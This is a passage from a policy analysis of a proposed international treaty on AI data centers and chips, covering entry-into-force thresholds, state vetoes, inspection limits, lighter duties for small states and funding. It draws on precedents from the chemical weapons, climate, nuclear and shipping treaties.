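The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also limits trade with non-members. It lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, to non-members. Since April 2000, members also may not buy Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members or sell to them. Some of these chemicals have ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is an ingredient of mustard gas but also of some inks and dyes. Members may still export Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, to non-members if the buyer's government certifies how they will be used.

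These rules gave the American chemical industry a commercial reason to support the convention, because the trade limits would have applied to American companies if the Senate had rejected it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the industry's main trade group, warned that these companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in export sales. Opponents disputed the figure, but they could not easily argue that the treaty would ruin an industry that supported it. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

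The chemical rules put pressure on a large producer because its customers could buy from other countries. The same pressure would not work with AI chips, because members that refused to trade with the United States would have no comparable supplier. Article VI could therefore bring in countries that buy chips, but would do little to persuade the United States, which designs most of them, to join.

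Restricting access to customers might put more pressure on Washington. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security to enter markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If many large importers of AI services made market access conditional on a treaty in a similar way, American companies might lobby for ratification, as the chemical industry did. A group of small states would have too few customers to create that pressure alone.

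The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers technology in return for restraint. Its Article IV recognizes every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls on parties that are able to share equipment and knowledge to do so, with consideration for the needs of developing regions. Scher and colleagues modeled their preamble on this treaty and count 191 parties to it. Most of those parties had no realistic prospect of building a nuclear weapon, so near-universal membership is possible even when most members have little to give up. Besides access to technology, many wanted assurance that their neighbors would not build nuclear weapons, but few states would worry in the same way about a neighbor's data center.

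Developing countries have long complained that export controls kept them from getting all the technology that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised. The draft AI treaty could lead to the same complaint because it presumes approval for exports of chips but not of the machines that make them.

The other problem is that a non-party can sometimes get the benefits without joining. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. A Gulf state with a gigawatt of installed chips might hope for similar treatment, but Corvo could not. If suppliers made such exceptions, *q* would rise for the non-parties most able to build large clusters.

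### The objection that a treaty would preserve inequality

Developing countries could object that a treaty would lock in today's distribution of computing power, which UN officials and some governments have long complained about. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a Paris summit in February 2025 that AI's power was "in the hands of a few", according to UN Geneva's *At AI Summit, diplomats and Pharrell mull destiny of tech revolution* (2025). A year later in India, he said that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). In July 2026 he called for developing countries to have the tools to build AI systems with their own data and languages, UN News (2026) reported.

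At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that small states often had no chance to contribute to rules that affected them. She also said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

These statements, most of them from one UN official, show that unequal access is a grievance. None of them is about declaring data centers, and they don't show what terms most developing countries would accept. Many of these countries are new to the subject. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

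The objection is weak against a treaty that requires only declarations, since every member could still build. It is much stronger against the 2025 draft, whose Article VI lets the Executive Council limit annual chip production to replacements and "modest expansion". The draft has no rule for dividing new production among countries. Suppose the world has 36 million H100e, and countries other than the United States and China have 10% of them, or 3.6 million. If the council allowed 5% annual growth and divided it in proportion to existing capacity, those countries would gain 180,000 H100e in the first year and their share would stay at 10%. If they received all of the growth, they would double their capacity in two years and have about 18% of the total.

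However, states without clusters don't have equal access now. American export licenses already influence who gets the best chips, and other governments have no vote on them. The draft's presumption of approval might be an improvement for a country that can't get a license, but a country that can already buy chips freely would lose some of that freedom.

A common reply to the objection is that these states already face AI's risks and have no control over them. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says that companies may develop models in only a couple of places but the risk can travel anywhere. He cites World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 digital incident response teams and low-income countries have six. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the summit, Mottley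 says that a state unable to understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

This is a good argument for wanting a treaty to exist, but states could still free ride. Barbados would be safer if inspectors visited American data centers, whether or not Barbados had joined. Joining would help it more if members received information that non-members did not, such as warnings about incidents or summaries of inspections. The 2025 draft sends its unfiltered information only to the United States and China. Sharing summaries with every member would cost little and would raise *D*, the extra safety from joining. American companies and security agencies would probably insist that the summaries leave out most details of individual sites.

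### The UN call of November 2026

On November 23, 2026, at the end of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua reported that he wanted it within a year and with independent oversight. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that lack the means to apply these measures.

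Gill had said before the summit that countries could use the proposal to build their own safety institutions, and that it was not a treaty or regulation. The list of contents does not include declaring data centers, counting chips or admitting inspectors. A state could therefore support the framework and still stay out of a treaty based on declared facilities.

The summit also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for building AI capacity. Without conditions, these proposals would help states like Corvo but give them no reason to join a treaty. The chip pools could give them a reason if the largest share of the computing power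 went to countries that had joined.

The United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown and organizers expected Chinese experts to attend, but the summit had no plan to negotiate a binding text. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the one-year deadline.

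## Entry-into-force rules, inspection limits and contributions

Although drafters can't change where the data centers are, they can decide which states must ratify before the treaty takes effect, how often inspectors may visit, which states have lighter duties and who pays. Each of these clauses shifts power or burdens between the states with the most to declare and the rest, and most have precedents in older treaties.

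### Who can stop the treaty from starting

The simplest entry-into-force rule requires a set number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, from any states. Hungary was the 65th to ratify, in October 1996, so the convention was set to take effect the following April. The US Senate approved it five days before that date. This rule alone would suit an AI treaty badly, because 65 states without a large cluster could bring the treaty into force and there would be nothing to inspect.

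A capacity rule avoids this by requiring the parties to hold more than a set share, *T*, of the world's AI computing capacity. If a state with share *s* stays out and everyone else joins, the parties hold 1 − *s*. The state can therefore block the treaty alone if

*s* ≥ 1 − *T*

The table applies this to the illustrative shares of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for all other states.

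| Parties must hold more than | Smallest groups that can start the treaty | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The United States, or China with all the others | Nobody |
| 25% | The United States | The United States |
| 75% | The United States with either China or the others | The United States |
| 85% | The United States and China | The United States, China |
| 90% | Everyone | The United States, China, the others as a group |

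With these shares, any rule that guarantees coverage of most of the world's capacity also gives the United States a veto. China gets one only at the 85% threshold. Any state can stay out of a treaty, but a state with a veto can also prevent the treaty from binding others, and can ask for concessions in return for ratifying.

The vetoes depend on uncertain estimates. If China's share were 10%, as customs data suggest, it could block the treaty only under a rule of 90% or more. The choice of what to count matters even more. If the treaty counted only known sites above 100,000 H100e, China's share would be less than 1.5%, and Malaysia's would be several times as large.

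### The Kyoto and shipping rules

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which committed industrialized countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, had a similar rule. According to the United Nations' treaty records, at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention had to ratify it, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The official table in UNFCCC's *Decisions adopted by the Conference of the Parties* puts the United States at 36.1% of those emissions, Russia at 17.4%, Japan at 8.5% and Germany at 7.4%.

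To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries that produced at least 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. No country had more than 45%, so at first none could block the protocol alone. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining countries had 63.9%, only 8.9 points more than needed, which gave Russia a veto. Australia, with 2.1%, also stayed out until 2007. That cut the margin to 6.8 points, so Japan or Germany could block the protocol too.

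Japan and Germany ratified in mid-2002, but Russia waited until November 2004. UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005) puts the ratifying countries' share at 61.6%, or 44.2% without Russia. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* explained that Russia's ratification had become vital, and Moscow benefited from that. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help the protocol's chances. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption and without the largest emitter in the group.

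One state's refusal to join could also give other states a veto over an AI treaty. Under an 80% rule, China couldn't block the treaty by itself. But if China stayed out, the other states would have 85% of the capacity at tracked sites, and any state with at least five percentage points could block it. The United Arab Emirates might come close, since Stargate UAE is due to have about 4% of that capacity in early 2028.

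Kyoto's negotiators avoided later disputes by fixing each country's share of emissions in advance, using the figures that 34 countries had reported by the day the protocol was adopted. Ukraine was not among the 34, so its ratification added nothing to the total. An AI treaty would have no such reports, because states would start declaring their capacity only after it took effect.

Scher and colleagues suggest a possible way around this in an appendix on how governments might build up to the proposed treaty. In the second stage of that process, the United States and China exchange confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of their data centers. Other countries voluntarily report how many large data centers they have. Negotiators could use fuller reports of this kind to draw up a table like Kyoto's.

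The date of the table would matter to China. If American capacity doubled from 75 units to 150 while China's grew from 15 to 19 and the rest stayed at 10, China's share would fall to about 11%. China would then have no veto under an 85% rule, so it should want an early date.

Shipping treaties use current totals instead of a fixed table. The main convention on safety at sea, adopted in 1974, needed ratification by 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A 2004 convention on ballast water, which can carry invasive species between ports, needed 30 states with 35%. In late 2015 new ratifications brought the total so close to 35% that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had the fleet figures checked. It was just short, but Finland's ratification raised it to 35.14% in September 2016, and the convention took effect a year later.

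AI capacity grows much faster than the world's fleet, so measuring the parties' share against a current total would cause more trouble in an AI treaty. Suppose the parties had 84 of the world's 100 units of capacity, one short of an 85% requirement. If a non-party then added five units, the parties' share would fall to 80%.

Shipping treaties also assign each ship to the state where its owner registers it. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of world tonnage, although foreigners own most of those ships. An AI treaty that credited capacity to host states would likewise give Malaysia weight for chips that belong to foreign companies.

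A 2009 convention on ship recycling could enter into force only once its parties had 40% of world tonnage and a minimum amount of recycling capacity, so that it would not start without the countries that take ships apart. An AI treaty could require a share of both chip production and computing capacity. Limits on sales to non-parties might then work from the first day, but Taiwan and perhaps South Korea would gain a veto.

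### The 44 states of the nuclear test ban

A treaty can also list the states that must ratify it before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect 180 days after every state in its Annex 2 has ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT*, 2026). The annex lists 44 states that had nuclear research or power reactors when the treaty was negotiated.

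Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists nine of the 44 as missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

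In 1996 India objected to a rule that the treaty could not take effect for anyone until India ratified it, and it has stayed out since. Holdouts can also blame one another. In September 2026, RIA Novosti reported, a Russian foreign ministry official called the treaty's prospects hazy because of the position of several countries, including the United States.

A long list is risky even if most states on it are willing. If each of *n* states independently has a 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them ratify is 0.9^*n*.

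| States on the list | Number | Chance that all ratify |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 2 | 81% |
| States with a known site above 100,000 H100e | 4 | 66% |
| States with a known site above 10,000 H100e | 8 | 43% |
| A list as long as the test ban's | 44 | 1% |

States' decisions to ratify affect one another. China might ratify soon after the United States did, which would raise the chances of entry into force, or each might wait for the other. There is still little reason for an AI treaty to list Portugal or Norway among the states that must ratify, since neither has enough capacity to justify letting it block the treaty for all the others.

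Some verification can begin before a treaty takes effect. The test ban's organization already runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, but it can't make on-site inspections until the ban is in force. If an AI treaty were delayed in the same way, its verifiers would have little more than satellite images and public records to rely on.

### Starting early or waiting for the main hosts

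Under a 20% rule, the treaty could start without the United States and cover at most a quarter of the world's capacity. Early members would open their sites to inspectors while most of the world's large clusters stayed closed. Under an 85% rule, no member would have to open its sites unless both the United States and China did too, but either country could delay the treaty indefinitely.

An early start would let the treaty body hire inspectors and test its procedures on a few sites. It might also put pressure on states outside the treaty through trade limits, though much less on the United States than the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

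Waiting for the two main hosts to join isn't always enough either. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped advanced AI development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. A treaty meant to halt development would need a minimum number of members as well as a high share of capacity. A treaty meant only to make large sites transparent could start with fewer members.

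Drafters could also let each state choose to be bound before the treaty's entry-into-force conditions are met. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set demanding conditions but allowed any state to waive them for itself. Most did, but Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver and were not bound until 1994. In an AI treaty, Norway might waive the 85% condition while China kept it.

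The treaty could also start in two steps. Once members held 20% of world capacity, they would set up the treaty body and begin keeping national registers. They would hand over the registers and admit inspectors only when their share passed 85%. The United States and China could still block inspections, but they couldn't stop the preparations. Early members would be ready to declare their sites without having exposed them to states that hadn't joined.

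Entry-into-force rules normally apply only once. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, and the protocol continued without it. If the United States left an AI treaty that every state had joined, the others would still have to declare their sites, although they had only a quarter of the world's capacity. A clause could suspend inspections whenever the parties' share fell below a set level. That would protect the remaining members, but the largest member could threaten to leave and thereby stop all inspections.

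### Limits on inspections

A limit on inspections is the most direct relief for a state with many sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one for its less sensitive plants, which make either Schedule 3 chemicals or organic chemicals that are not on any of its lists. According to the text published by OPCW, the convention's inspection agency, a state with *N* such plant sites can receive no more inspections a year than

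3 + 0.05 × *N*, or 20 if that is lower

No site may receive more than two routine inspections a year. The agency chooses sites at random, weighted by geographical balance and what it knows about each plant. It must announce each inspection at least 120 hours ahead, and the inspection may last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

The next table applies the formula to AI data centers. It assumes inspectors use their full allowance, are equally likely to choose any site, and visit a site twice only if the state has no other site.

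| Declared AI sites | Result of the formula | Inspections allowed a year | Inspections at two per site | Chance that a given site is inspected in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 20 | 30% |
| 80 | 7 | 7 | 160 | 9% |

The formula reduces the number of visits by 153 a year for the state with 80 sites, but doesn't reduce it for the state with one site. Apart from rounding, a site's chance of a visit in a given year is 3 ÷ *N* + 5%, where *N* is the state's number of sites, so it falls toward 5% as *N* grows. The maximum of 20 visits takes effect at 340 sites. If a very low threshold made a country declare 5,000 clusters, each would have a 0.4% chance of a visit in a given year.

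The 42 known American sites above 100,000 H100e would receive five inspections a year between them, instead of the 84 needed to visit each one twice. Inspectors would visit Colossus 2 about once every eight years on average. They could visit Waltham Cross in Britain and Ulanqab in China twice a year, although each has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. The formula would sharply reduce the total American burden but make the burden per site more unequal, and China would have good grounds to object.

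Limits on visits also make cheating safer. If a state breaks the rules at one site, and any inspector who goes there would notice, the chance of discovery within five years is 83% with ten declared sites and three visits a year, but 37% with 80 sites and seven visits a year. If a state with 80 sites broke the rules at eight of them, inspectors would have a 54% chance of visiting at least one of the eight in the first year. The formula therefore works better against cheating at many sites than at one.

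That is a reasonable compromise for ordinary chemical plants, most of which have never been involved with weapons. DESNZ, the British ministry that handles these inspections, describes their purpose as building confidence and deterring violations. With AI, one very large site may be enough for a forbidden training run, and the convention's five-day notice period would be too long. An operator would have trouble removing 100,000 chips unnoticed in that time, but could easily stop a training run and delete the files.

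The convention has stricter rules for more dangerous chemicals. For example, the minimum notice for inspecting plants that make Schedule 2 chemicals is 48 hours. An AI treaty could likewise require regular inspections of every site above 100,000 H100e and apply the formula only to smaller ones. The United States would lose most of its relief at the large sites, but it would keep some if a low threshold covered hundreds or thousands of other sites.

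Choosing sites in proportion to their capacity would also let inspectors see more of a state's computing power with the same number of visits. If one of a state's 80 sites had a quarter of its total capacity, that site would receive an average of 1.75 of the seven visits each year, compared with 0.09 if every site were equally likely to be chosen. Smaller sites would become better places to hide something than larger ones, although they have less computing power.

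Other evidence can partly make up for fewer visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection limits do not apply to challenge inspections, and an AI treaty would need the same exception. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A large project at an uninspected site would need many people to stay silent. A state that wanted a low limit on visits could offer permanent monitoring devices or protected staff interviews in exchange.

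### Lighter duties for states with little to declare

In the 1970s the IAEA introduced small quantities protocols, which suspend most of the usual nuclear safeguards duties for states with very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. About 100 states have one. Under the original version, a state did not have to send an initial report on its nuclear material or accept routine inspections. It also did not have to give the agency details of a new reactor until six months before nuclear material arrived there.

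The IAEA could not check whether a state still qualified, because the protocol suspended the reports and inspections needed to do so. The agency's board revised the standard text in 2005. States with the new version must send an initial report, give notice as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, and accept inspections. But the agency could not impose the revision on states with an existing protocol. Saudi Arabia still had the old version while it was building its first research reactor, and did not announce until 2023 that it would give up the protocol.

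An AI treaty could offer lighter duties without repeating this mistake:

| Largest site in the state | States with known sites of this size | Reports | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 H100e | Most states | National total once a year, and notice of any larger site when the government approves it | None, but inspectors may ask to visit |
| 10,000 to 100,000 H100e | Indonesia, Norway, Australia, Portugal | Full register once a year | Up to the limit in the chemical formula |
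| Above 100,000 H100e | United States, Malaysia, United Kingdom, China | Full register every 90 days | Two a year at each site above 100,000 H100e, and the formula for the rest |

Early notice matters because a state can go from the lowest level to the highest in one step, as the United Arab Emirates will when Stargate UAE opens. The first two buildings took about a year and a half to build, so notice at approval would give inspectors at least that long to prepare. A rule copied from the original nuclear protocol would give them six months.

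If duties depended only on the size of a state's largest site, a state with ten sites of 9,000 H100e would have the lightest duties despite a total of 90,000. The treaty could therefore also limit the national total at the lowest level to, for example, 20,000 H100e. Inspectors could check each state's declared total independently against manufacturers' sales records, but smuggled chips would be missing from both.

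States with little to declare would gain most from this arrangement. For the invented state of Corvo, the costs of joining exceeded the benefits by $1.4 million a year. If lighter duties cut its membership cost from $2 million to $500,000, the benefits would slightly exceed the costs and Corvo would join. Estria, which plans to build a data center, would stay out even if membership were free, because it cares mainly about the extra income it could earn if the data center were not inspected.

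The states that declare the most would keep nearly all their duties and would learn less about what happened in other states. In return, the treaty body could send its inspectors to the sites with the most computing power instead of to states with almost none. The main risk is that a state with light duties hosts a secret cluster for someone else. The right to visit on request is therefore worth keeping even if inspectors rarely use it.

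One variant of the draft by Scher and colleagues offers temporary relief. States would declare and consolidate data centers above 100,000 H100e within ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would spread the work of finding small clusters over more time and let intelligence agencies improve their methods. But every state would end up with the same duties, and the delay would give some of them more time to hide chips.

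### Who pays

Under Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the treaty body, on a scale that the council sets. Other states would still have to pay for their own national offices.

The United Nations charges its members mainly according to national income. Poor countries get reductions, and no state pays more than 22% of the regular budget. The United States pays that maximum, and China pays about 20%. The International Maritime Organization charges mainly by the shipping tonnage registered in each state, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are among its largest contributors. They can recover the money from the fees foreign shipowners pay to register there.

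Suppose an AI treaty body cost $100 million a year and every state joined. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council members pay equally | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Council members pay by capacity | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| UN scale | 22 | 20 | 58 |
| All states pay by capacity | 75 | 15 | 10 |

The United States would pay least under the UN scale, while China would pay least under a charge based on capacity. The other states would pay least if only council members contributed. A capacity charge is the simplest to justify, since the states with the most chips create most of the work. It could be unwelcome in the Gulf, however. If the United Arab Emirates had 4% of the world's capacity, it would pay about $4 million, several times its share under the UN scale. Like the shipping registries, the UAE could pass the cost on to the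 companies that use its sites.

Charging by capacity gives states only a small incentive to declare less than they have. With 36 million H100e in the world, the charge would be about $2.80 a year for each. Hiding a site of 100,000 H100e would save roughly $280,000 a year, compared with about $3.6 billion to build it. States are more likely to argue about the unit of measurement. Chinese sites tend to have less computing capacity per megawatt than American ones, so China would pay a smaller share if the treaty charged by H100e than if it charged by power.

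These sums would hardly influence a government's decision to join, but they matter more if a large contributor stops paying. If the United States withheld its contribution, the treaty body would lose $75 million under the capacity rule but only $22 million under the UN scale. The United States has often paid the United Nations late, and in 2000 it persuaded the other members to lower the maximum share from 25% to 22%. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems now threaten the monitoring of the nuclear test ban.

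The draft by Scher and colleagues is especially exposed to this problem because its two initial payers, the United States and China, also have the most to inspect. The council adopts the budget by consensus, so either state could reduce inspections of its own sites by refusing to approve the money for them. Small states would pay nothing to the treaty body, but they would have no vote on how many inspectors it could hire. If every member paid a small contribution and voted on the budget, inspections would depend less on two governments.

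A treaty could also charge each state for the inspections it receives. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for states that had chemical weapons to destroy, on the principle that the owner should pay for checking their destruction. In an AI treaty, this charge would give the states with the most sites another reason to demand a low limit on inspections.

Companies could pay the contributions instead of governments. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers collect money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. A similar charge on large AI data centers would fall mostly on the five American companies that hold most of the world's computing capacity. The US government could still cut off the money, but only by forbidding the companies to pay, which would be harder to present as a budget delay.
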